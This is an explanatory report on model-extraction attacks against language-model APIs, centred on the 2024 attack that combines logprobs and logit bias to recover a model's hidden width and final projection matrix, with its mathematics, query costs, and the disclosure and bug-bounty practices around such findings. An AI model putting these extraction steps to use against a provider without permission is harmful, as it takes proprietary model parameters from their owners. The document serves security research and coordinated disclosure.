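# Reporting model-extraction flaws to AI providers, and withholding architectural details from publication

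## What AI providers keep secret and how an API can reveal it

AI providers such as OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own servers and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send in text and get text back. Providers usually keep the size and internal design of their models secret, along with the billions of learned numbers that make a model work. A model-extraction attack uses queries to the API to recover part of this secret information. As with any security flaw, someone who discovers such an attack has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. They also have to decide whether to publish the information the attack recovered.

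In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) described an attack of this kind on several OpenAI models. They learned the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI was then selling, by querying the API, and OpenAI confirmed the figure. Their table of results has an asterisk in place of the figure because OpenAI asked them not to publish it.

### What an API returns

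A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The provider's software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

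The calculation depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training has set. Along the way the model represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model; in the LLaMA family it runs from 4,096 to 8,192. In the last step the model multiplies the final list by a large table of weights, the projection matrix, and so obtains one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues:

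f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the final list of h numbers, and W is the projection matrix, with l rows (one per token) and h columns. If z is the list of logits, the softmax gives token i the probability e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j.

Suppose a toy model with only four tokens in its vocabulary has to continue the words "The ship sailed into the". Its output might look like this:

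| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 5 | 83.1% | −0.19 |
| sunset | 3 | 11.2% | −2.19 |
| bay | 2 | 4.1% | −3.19 |
| fog | 1 | 1.5% | −4.19 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, or logprob. Any two words differ by the same amount in the logprob column as in the logit column. Harbour and fog, for example, differ by four in both. Anyone who can see the logprobs therefore knows the logits, apart from one constant added to all of them.

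Production APIs do not return all of these numbers for every query. One that did would reveal a great deal. At the time of the 2024 attack, OpenAI's API could return logprobs for the five most likely tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, which raised or lowered the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens by as much as 100 before the softmax. Developers have legitimate uses for this, such as keeping a model's output within a required format.

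Together, the two features let a user get around the limit. Suppose the toy model's API shows only the top two logprobs, which hides fog. If a user adds a bias of 4 to fog, its logit rises to 5, level with harbour's, and the API reports both tokens at −0.78. The user subtracts the bias and learns that fog's logit was originally 4 below harbour's. With enough queries, the same method recovers the score of every token in a real model's vocabulary. A user can then work out the model's width from many such lists of scores, because the lists can vary in only as many independent directions as the model has hidden numbers.

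The width matters mainly because it tends to correlate with a model's total parameter count. The projection matrix itself is a small part of the model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted language models and counts architectural details, along with the weights, among the provider's assets. According to the review, an outside caller can observe the text of the reply, any logprobs, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a piece of text, which some APIs sell) and the time the reply takes. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who learns only from the content of replies, not their timing. They also mention methods that don't depend on logprobs. An attacker whose program shares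 a server with the model can recover the sizes of its hidden layers, but few attackers can get onto a provider's server. Other researchers have compared a model's scores on public benchmarks with those of models of known size, which gives only an estimate of its size. The API attack gave an exact figure to researchers who had only a customer's access and OpenAI's permission to try.

### Parameters, behaviour and hidden text

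"Model extraction" covers more than recovering a model's parameters. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use the term for any attack that replicates a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, whether the attacker wants its architecture or only its capabilities. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want accuracy, meaning a copy that performs as well as the original on some kind of task, such as labelling images, and those who want fidelity, meaning a copy that gives nearly the same output as the original on every valid input.

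Distillation usually aims for accuracy: a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The imitation may have a different width and number of layers, and its developer need never learn the original's architecture. The 2024 attack instead recovers a projection matrix from the original model. The recovered weights match the provider's up to a mathematical transformation, but they can't be used on their own to produce text because all the earlier layers are missing.

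Providers now also hide or summarise the reasoning traces that many current models write before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can produce "a long internal chain of thought" before they respond. Researchers who found ways to access these traces made their own disclosures in 2026. A leaked trace reveals no weights or architecture, but a competitor can use it as training material for distillation.

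A provider can stop its API from leaking a projection matrix by changing a few settings, though this inconveniences customers who used them. Distillation is harder to stop because the answers a copier collects are the product the provider sells. The main subject here is exact parameters and architectural details, with distillation and hidden reasoning included for comparison.

Providers have reasons to worry about extraction beyond the loss of the model. Wang and Luan point out that a successful extraction can be a first step towards recovering training data or finding inputs that reliably make the model fail. This risk is clearest when the attacker has a working copy. It is much less clear that one layer is enough for either attack, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a single layer.

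### What providers say they withhold

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard type of network for language models, trained first to predict the next token and then to follow human preferences. It gives no further details about the architecture, "including model size", or about the hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness. Google also kept the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model secret that year. Carlini and colleagues quote the statement in its technical report that these details "are withheld from external publication".

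Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company withheld GPT-4's details primarily because it did not want competitors to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, Fortune). He said safety would become a reason later, once models could easily do great harm.

"Safety" can also mean two things. Sutskever meant the risk that someone who learns how a very capable model was made will build another and misuse it. Carlini and colleagues interpret OpenAI's wording as a worry that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. A model's width is a very small part of the recipe for building one, but it might be more useful to someone attacking that particular model, so anyone who argues for withholding it needs to specify which danger they mean.

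OpenAI now publishes somewhat more about its training data and hardware than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document under the European Union's AI Act, gives the quantity of data in broad bands: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Each of these is the highest band on the form and has no upper limit, so the true quantities could be far larger. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has also said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training, at a site in Texas. In 2023 OpenAI would not discuss hardware at all. The number of chips alone does not show how much computation went into the model, because that also depends on how long they ran.

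The European form has no field for architecture, and OpenAI says nothing about it in the space for other information. The GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't give the network's size or type in its section on data and training, where a reader would expect to find them.

Google discloses a little more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) identifies the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts Transformer but gives no width, number of layers or parameter count. In such a model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, the "experts" that the model selects for it, so a developer can enlarge the model without a matching rise in computation per token. Its total size depends heavily on the number of experts, which the width does not reveal, so an outsider who learned the width would have a weaker basis for guessing the model's size.

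Later cards in the series add little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, describes its model as a development of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The cards for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) each name the previous version as the basis. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) for architecture, and that card refers them to Gemini 3 Pro. The paragraph about experts is therefore five steps back from the September model.

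The same company is open about its Gemma models, which anyone can download. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters and explains which design each model uses. The sizes would be hard to keep secret, since anyone who has the weights can count the parameters. The contrast with Gemini fits a commercial motive, because Google earns money from access to Gemini and gives Gemma away. A safety motive is also possible, since it would apply most strongly to a company's most capable models.

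Anthropic disclosed in its system card for *Claude Fable 5* that the model has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners, but with additional safeguards. It described the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. Providers are thus willing to publish some facts about how their models are related, but the OpenAI and Google documents described above still omit the figures that the 2024 attack could recover.

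### Earlier work on stealing models and reporting flaws

Carlini and colleagues trace the study of model stealing to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and others, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. (Tramèr also co-wrote the 2024 paper.) Services at the time, including Amazon Machine Learning and the smaller company BigML, let customers train simple models and sell predictions from them. Their APIs returned a confidence score with each prediction, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that this was often enough to reconstruct the model.

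The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The service returns this probability as a confidence score. The conversion formula is known and reversible, so each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, which eleven well-chosen queries can determine. A provider can defend against this by returning only the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction then took many more queries but was still possible. Logprobs serve the same role in a language model's API as confidence scores did in these older services.

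Over the following years, other researchers extended exact extraction to neural networks, but only to small ones with a simple structure. Carlini and colleagues list the reasons these methods fail on commercial language models. The methods change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, but language models take discrete tokens as input, which cannot be changed slightly. Language models also contain components, such as attention, that the earlier attacks cannot handle. They are orders of magnitude larger, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision. The 2024 attack avoided these obstacles by targeting only the last layer, which is a plain matrix.

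The procedure for reporting such a discovery comes from software security. In the 1990s, many people who found a security flaw immediately posted the details on public mailing lists, partly because vendors tended to ignore private reports. Vendors complained that this helped attackers before a fix existed. Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed time. Carlini and colleagues use its older name, responsible disclosure.

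The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a default of 45 days in 2000. The custom of 90 days comes mostly from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Project Zero gave a vendor 90 days and then published, whether or not the vendor had finished a fix. The deadline put pressure on vendors but left most of them enough time to write and distribute a patch.

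A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted AI model for every customer at once by changing its API, whereas a browser maker has to wait for millions of people to install an update, so a disclosure window of the same length should protect more users. But disclosure is also harder, because details of a software flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users have the patch, while closing the leak doesn't change the model's width, which stays sensitive for as long as the provider wants to keep it secret.

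## Showing that an API leaks a model's size, and at what cost

In the winter of 2023–24, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack on OpenAI's API could reveal a model's size. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the API features that the attack used, so it no longer works in its original form, but the mathematics behind it still applies to most language models.

### Why the outputs reveal the width

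The model's last step multiplies h hidden numbers by the projection matrix W to give l logits, where l is much larger than h. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 hidden numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

The proof takes two lines. Suppose an attacker collects the logits for n different prompts and makes each prompt's logits a column of a matrix Q.

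1. Each column of Q is W · g(p) for some prompt p, so Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden lists g(p₁), …, g(pₙ).
2. Every column of Q is therefore a combination of the h columns of W, so Q has at most h independent columns.

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. Q has rank h if and only if W and H both do. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is very likely with more than h varied prompts, since otherwise the model would leave part of its width unused.

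For example, suppose the four-token toy model has a width of two, so each row of W holds two weights. Prompt A below is "The ship sailed into the", with the same logits as before, and B and C are two other prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A: g = (2, 1) | Prompt B: g = (1, 3) | Prompt C: g = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| sunset | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| bay | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
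| fog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of logits. Column C is column A minus column B, so it adds no new direction. The logits for any further prompt will also be some multiple of A plus some multiple of B. The outsider can therefore conclude that the model has two hidden numbers without seeing W or g.

A real API returns logprobs, which differ from the logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. The attacker can remove this constant by choosing one reference token and subtracting its logprob from all the others. Each difference is a row of W minus the reference token's row, multiplied by g(p). This has the same form as before, so the proof still holds. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They subtracted the average logprob instead, which also removes the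 constant.

### Counting the large singular values

Computers store logits with limited precision, and because of rounding errors, no column of Q is an exact combination of the others. An exact calculation of the rank would therefore give too high a number. The attack instead uses singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the independent directions in which a set of lists varies and measures the variation along each. These measurements are called singular values.

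For the three columns in the toy example, the singular values are about 9.4, 2.8 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a small positive number, still far below the other two. The attacker sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, finds the biggest ratio between neighbours and counts the values before that drop.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose width is 2,048. They can't find the width with fewer than 2,048 prompts, because n lists can't vary in more than n directions and every singular value is large. With more prompts, the additional singular values are tiny, so a sharp drop appears after the 2,048th.

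### Tests on models of known width

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, whose widths are public, because a sharp drop in a graph doesn't prove that the count equals the width.

| Model | True width | Width recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
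| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

In a blog post about the paper, Carlini and colleagues attribute Pythia's missing dimension to its type of normalisation. Just before the last layer, most language models rescale the hidden list to a standard size. One common method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the list's average, which removes one direction of variation. A bias term added afterwards can restore it.

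The attack can also reveal which normalization method a model uses. If an attacker subtracts the average logits over all prompts, the bias term cancels, and the number of dimensions the logits span falls by one for a model with LayerNorm. It doesn't fall for a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean of the activations. The test correctly identified the method for the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA designs. It also showed the expected drop for OpenAI's ada and babbage, so the API was leaking their normalization method as well as their width.

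The error of 11 for GPT-2 Small is more informative. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 queries, looked directly at its hidden lists and found that they varied in only 757 directions. When they recalculated at higher precision, all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The attack had correctly measured the width the model was effectively using. A count of singular values can therefore be lower than the official width, and a careful report should allow for this.

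Rounding the model's weights made little difference. Many providers store each weight in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which adds noise to the logits. Carlini and colleagues compressed LLaMA 7B to 8 bits and to 4 bits, and recovered the same width with the same number of queries. The method also worked when Finlayson and colleagues tested it on several smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024. Each time, the singular values dropped exactly at the model's width.

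### Recovering the last layer

The same calculation yields most of the information in W. The decomposition factors Q into U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. If the attacker keeps only the h large ones, U · Σ equals W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

No amount of querying can remove this uncertainty completely. If the developer of the toy model halves every weight in the first column of W and doubles the first hidden number, every logit stays the same, so a customer can't tell the two versions apart. In a real model, the earlier layers can compensate for this kind of change. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only logits can't recover W exactly.

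To measure how good a recovered matrix was, the researchers found the G that brought it closest to the true W and calculated the typical remaining difference. For the six open models, this ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006. The weights of a randomly initialised model differ from the true ones by about 0.02, at least 30 times as much. The freedom to choose G doesn't explain the close match, because for LLaMA 7B, each column has only 4,096 adjustable numbers to fit 32,000 weights.

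In theory, an attacker can reduce the uncertainty further. Normalisation gives all the hidden lists the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and W stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who works out the ellipse's exact shape knows W up to a rotation, which leaves about h²/2 unknown numbers instead of h². Carlini and colleagues made this work on a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters.

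Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated that an attacker needs about h²/2 lists of logits to fit the ellipse, compared with about h for the simpler attack. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would cost about $1,056 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The number of steps needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width. Extrapolating from timings on small cases, they estimated that the fitting would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

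### Why the method stops there

The attack depends on the model's last step being a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers contain non-linear functions, whose outputs aren't simply weighted sums of their inputs, so an attacker who has recovered the last layer can't use the same calculation to recover the one before it. Carlini and colleagues say that even a single non-linearity breaks the attack, and that extending it directly to the whole model will probably not work.

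Later theoretical work shows that non-linearity doesn't always prevent model extraction. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the component that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. They considered a very small model with a single attention "head" and let the attacker submit any lists of numbers as input.

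When the input is a single list, the output reveals some of the weights directly. With two lists, the softmax inside the attention head becomes a simple function that the attacker can reverse, so each output gives one linear equation in the remaining weights. The attacker needs about d² queries for a model of width d. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used much the same idea to extract logistic regression models.

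Production models don't meet these conditions. Their customers submit tokens and can't choose the numbers that enter an attention layer. The models also have many heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that even a single layer with several heads can compute the same function with different weights, so queries alone can't determine its weights unless the attacker makes further assumptions about them.

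### What the attack cost

The cheapest reliable method used one of the API's five logprobs for the reference token R and the other four for chosen tokens raised by a large bias B. If y stands for a logprob that the API returns and z for an original logit, then for each chosen token i:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query thus gave four logits relative to the reference token. Carlini and colleagues also devised a way to get five by solving a small system of equations instead of using a reference token. This method was more sensitive to rounding. In tests it needed 0.64 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the simpler method, and its results were accurate to about half as many bits.

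To find the width h, the attacker needs logits for slightly more than h tokens on each of slightly more than h prompts. This many tokens is enough because the lists of logits still vary in h directions. Collecting these roughly h² logits takes about h²/4 queries, at four logits per query. Recovering the whole matrix requires logits for all l tokens in the vocabulary, which takes about l × h/4 queries.

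For babbage, which has a width of 2,048, the formulas give these numbers:

- Width: 2,048² / 4 ≈ 1.05 million queries
- Matrix: 50,257 × 2,048 / 4 ≈ 25.7 million queries

The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is that of GPT-2, which the original GPT-3 models shared. Carlini and colleagues give upper limits of 4 million and 40 million queries, so the estimates fit. They had OpenAI's permission to test five models, with these results:

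| Model | Width | Queries for width | Cost | Queries for matrix | Cost | Error in matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million* | $12* | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million* | $2,000* | not attempted |
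| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million* | $8,000* | not attempted |

*This is an estimate. The paper gives 4 million queries for babbage-002's matrix, but this looks like a misprint. The formula gives 38.9 million for the vocabulary of 101,281 tokens that Finlayson and colleagues list in their 2025 paper.

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers also compared the matrices recovered from ada and babbage with the real weights, and the remaining errors were about as small as those for GPT-2. Recovering the two matrices cost $16 in total.

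The researchers seem to have used more queries than the minimum to find the widths, judging by the dollar figures. According to the formulas, extracting babbage's matrix should take about 25 times as many queries as finding its width, but it cost only six times as much. The two ratios would roughly agree if finding the width took close to 4 million queries.

The GPT-3.5 models cost more to attack partly because gpt-3.5-turbo added seven billed tokens of overhead to every query. This overhead raises the price of each logit from half a token to 2.25 tokens for an attacker who sends one token, receives one back and learns four logits per query. Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost by making the model repeat a chosen token several times, which let them read four more logits at each repetition without sending a new query.

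In their 2024 work, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different logprobs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. If an attacker mixes logits from different copies, the lists will vary in more directions than they should. The researchers therefore left two tokens without a bias, because the gap between their logprobs identifies the copy that answered. Each query then yields only three new logits, and the attacker has to repeat queries until one copy has supplied a complete list.

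They calculated the cost of getting enough full lists to describe the last layer's output space, assuming gpt-3.5-turbo's prices, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096. The cost was $512 for an API that always gives the same answer and $2,724 for one that switches between four versions. Carlini and colleagues' estimate of $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct falls within this range.

### From width to number of parameters

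The width gives a rough estimate of the total number of parameters if the number of layers is also known. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention part with four matrices of size h × h. It also has a feed-forward part with two matrices that are h wide and 4h long. Together these contain 4h² + 8h² = 12h² weights, so for the whole model:

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × h²

The token embeddings, the table that turns each token into its initial list of numbers, add another l × h. Newer designs differ slightly. For a model built like Llama 3 8B, a formula in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 13 × layers × h².

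The estimate works well for OpenAI's older models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists a model with a width of 1,024 and 24 layers. The rule gives 302 million parameters, or about 353 million with the embeddings, and the published figure is 350 million. For another GPT-3 model, with a width of 2,048 and 24 layers, the estimate with embeddings is 1.31 billion, and the published figure is 1.3 billion.

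These are the widths the attack found for ada and babbage. EleutherAI, a research group, had already compared the two models' benchmark scores with those in the GPT-3 paper and concluded that ada probably had about 350 million parameters and babbage about 1.3 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, ada scored 43.4% and the paper's 350-million-parameter model scored 43.6%. The extracted widths independently support this conclusion.

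But the attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, which in this case came from the GPT-3 paper. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes two models with a width of 2,048. One has 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, and the other has 48 layers and 2.9 billion. The smaller one has the same width and number of layers as GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it has 400 million more parameters because its vocabulary is larger.

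Common design practice somewhat narrows the range of likely sizes for a given width. Finlayson and colleagues, who applied this reasoning to gpt-3.5-turbo in 2024, point out that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and that unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. The difference in performance may be small, however. In experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), changing a model's shape while keeping its size fixed altered its prediction error by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A developer with a reason to build an unusually deep model could do so with little loss in performance, and an outsider would then misjudge its size from its width.

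Width is an even less reliable guide to parameter count in mixture-of-experts models, because a developer can add experts to the feed-forward part of each layer without changing the width. A model with a width of 4,096 and 32 ordinary layers has about 6.4 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings. With eight full-sized experts in each layer it has about 36 billion, and with 64 it has about 277 billion. If each token uses only one expert, all three versions do about the same amount of calculation per token.

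*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's total size from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its parameters, and larger models can store more. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models and found that its estimates are usually within a factor of three of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the scores tracked the total number of parameters better than the number used for each token. A model that refuses to answer some questions will look smaller than it is.

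Ellis and colleagues estimated a model's depth and total size from the time it takes to reply. For long prompts, this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers times the width, so an attacker with an estimate of the width can estimate the depth. On open models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers used the true width. Their method of estimating the width works with one logprob per token and no logit bias, which is the access that the more restricted APIs of 2026 give. Its estimates were off by 23% on average, and it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack.

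### Evidence a provider can use

A provider can check its own records to see whether a report gives the correct width for its model. Researchers should include the prompts, the API settings and the rule they used to find the drop in the singular values, so that the provider's engineers can repeat the measurement and see which settings cause the leak.

Tests on open models matter most when the provider has not agreed to an extraction. Google's API had the features the attack needed, but Carlini and colleagues report no extracted width for a Google model. The case they could make to Google rested on those features and on the results for open models such as LLaMA. Such tests also give the provider an idea of the margin of error, including underestimates like the one for GPT-2 Small.

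The cost shows who could realistically carry out the attack. Almost any customer can afford $2 to learn babbage's width, while $8,000 for a GPT-3.5 matrix would deter a casual user but not a competing company. Engineers can also use the cost as a baseline for judging a fix, by calculating how many queries the same attack would need after they change the API.

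## Getting permission to test and staying within it

Researchers can run an extraction attack on an open model such as LLaMA without asking anyone, because the model runs on their own computers. A test on a commercial model uses the provider's servers and, if the attack succeeds, reveals information the provider wants to keep secret. Researchers can ask the provider for approval, rely on a published bug-bounty policy (a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws), or open an ordinary customer account and start testing.

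Model-extraction queries look much the same to a provider whether they come from a researcher or a thief. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence team called model extraction a new form of intellectual property theft, according to PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models*. Google also pays researchers who report ways to steal its models. A researcher who has permission can show that their queries are research rather than theft.

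### OpenAI's approval in 2024

Carlini and colleagues chose the five OpenAI models they attacked because these were the only production models for which they could get advance permission. This limited what they could prove. GPT-4's API had the same weakness, but GPT-4 wasn't among the five.

The researchers extracted the whole projection matrix only from ada and babbage, which OpenAI retired in January 2024. For babbage-002 and the two GPT-3.5 models they stopped at the width "to preserve security of the weights". (One sentence in the paper has both attacks working on all five models. The table of results contradicts it and gives no reconstruction error for the three newer models, so the table is probably right.)

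The researchers lost little evidence by stopping, because the results for ada and babbage had already shown that the method recovers a matrix from a commercial API, and the widths showed that the newer models had the same leak. After a full extraction, they would also have had to protect part of a model that OpenAI was still selling.

After OpenAI confirmed the results, the researchers deleted all the data from the attack. This prevents anyone from stealing the two matrices from them, but it also means that nobody can recalculate the results from the original data, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's confirmation. That confirmation is fairly strong evidence, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a leak in its own product.

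An outsider who tests without the provider's help has no such check, and with a closed model might not notice an underestimate like the one for GPT-2 Small.

Carlini and colleagues had unusually good connections. Of the 14 authors, nine worked at Google DeepMind, one (Eric Wallace) worked at OpenAI, and four were at universities. A colleague inside a company can find the person who can approve a test and vouch for the people asking. These ties may well have helped with OpenAI, though the nine Google employees didn't publish a width for any Google model.

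Researchers don't need such ties to carry out the attack. Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same leak independently, all worked at the University of Southern California. Outsiders are more likely to have trouble getting protection from legal action and confirmation that their results are correct.

### Asking as an outsider, or not asking

A researcher with no inside contact can still write to the provider, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises approval. According to OpenAI's help pages, its disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives an email address for anyone unsure whether planned research fits its rules.

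OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Applicants are vetted, and OpenAI commissions the work and decides who gets it. Some members take part for only five to ten hours a year. This arrangement suits tests that OpenAI already wants, but is less useful to someone with an idea for an attack that OpenAI hasn't considered.

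Judging by the 2024 case, researchers requesting permission should name the models and give the approximate number of queries. They should also say whether they will recover only the models' width, what they will do with the data, and whether they want the provider to check the result. The drawback of asking is that the provider may refuse or take months to answer. It may also close the leak before the test, which protects the model but prevents the researchers from showing that the attack worked. Researchers who go ahead after a refusal will find it much harder to claim good faith than those who never asked.

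Many researchers simply test as customers. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes tests on commercial services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, using inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The researchers concede that such probing may break the services' terms. They considered a limited violation necessary to learn how real systems respond, and they kept their request rate low to avoid affecting other users.

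Their reasoning has some merit. A real attacker won't ask for approval, so a test from an ordinary account shows what an attacker could do, and the provider can't veto the test. But their attack only made the services give wrong answers. An extraction attack takes something the provider treats as valuable property, so the provider has more reason to object.

### What bug-bounty policies cover

A bug-bounty policy gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a programme with rewards, and another 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying for them.

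Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws. Nine invited reports of model extraction, and one excluded them. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies welcome these reports because their own intellectual property is at risk. Only three companies accepted reports of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight excluded them. A researcher who reports an extraction attack therefore has a good chance of having it accepted by a company whose policy covers AI flaws in detail, but most companies' policies don't cover extraction explicitly.

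In 2023, Google published one of the more precise tests for which reports qualify. A report qualifies if the attack extracts the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. Google excludes attacks that recover these imprecisely and attacks on models that aren't confidential.

The 2024 attack falls between these categories, so Google could defend deciding that it qualifies or that it doesn't. The attack gives the exact width, which is only one feature of an architecture, and the matrix it recovers is very accurate, but only up to an unknown transformation. Estimates of a model's size from factual questions or response times are clearly too rough to qualify. The criterion spares Google's staff from judging many guesses about Gemini's size, but it also gives researchers no reason to report a weak leak that someone else might later make more precise.

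In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws out of its programme for reporting abuse and into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists model theft among the flaws that qualify. But the scope may have narrowed. Miliani (2025) reports in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* that Google wants attacks that extract "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters". If Google applies this wording strictly, extracting a single layer wouldn't qualify because it isn't complete, and neither would finding a model's width, which isn't a parameter.

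Google also pays much less for model theft than for attacks on users. It offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It offers up to $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. If a Google model's matrix cost as much to extract as the more expensive GPT-3.5 one, a researcher would lose money even with the full base reward.

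Microsoft ranks the same kind of flaw much higher. Its severity table for AI systems gives the top rating, "Critical", to inferring a model's confidential architecture or weights through the model's normal interface. The attack must be sufficiently accurate, but Microsoft doesn't define this with a number. The rating helps Microsoft's staff decide which reports are most serious and doesn't set a price. Testers must also follow Microsoft's separate rules for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent.

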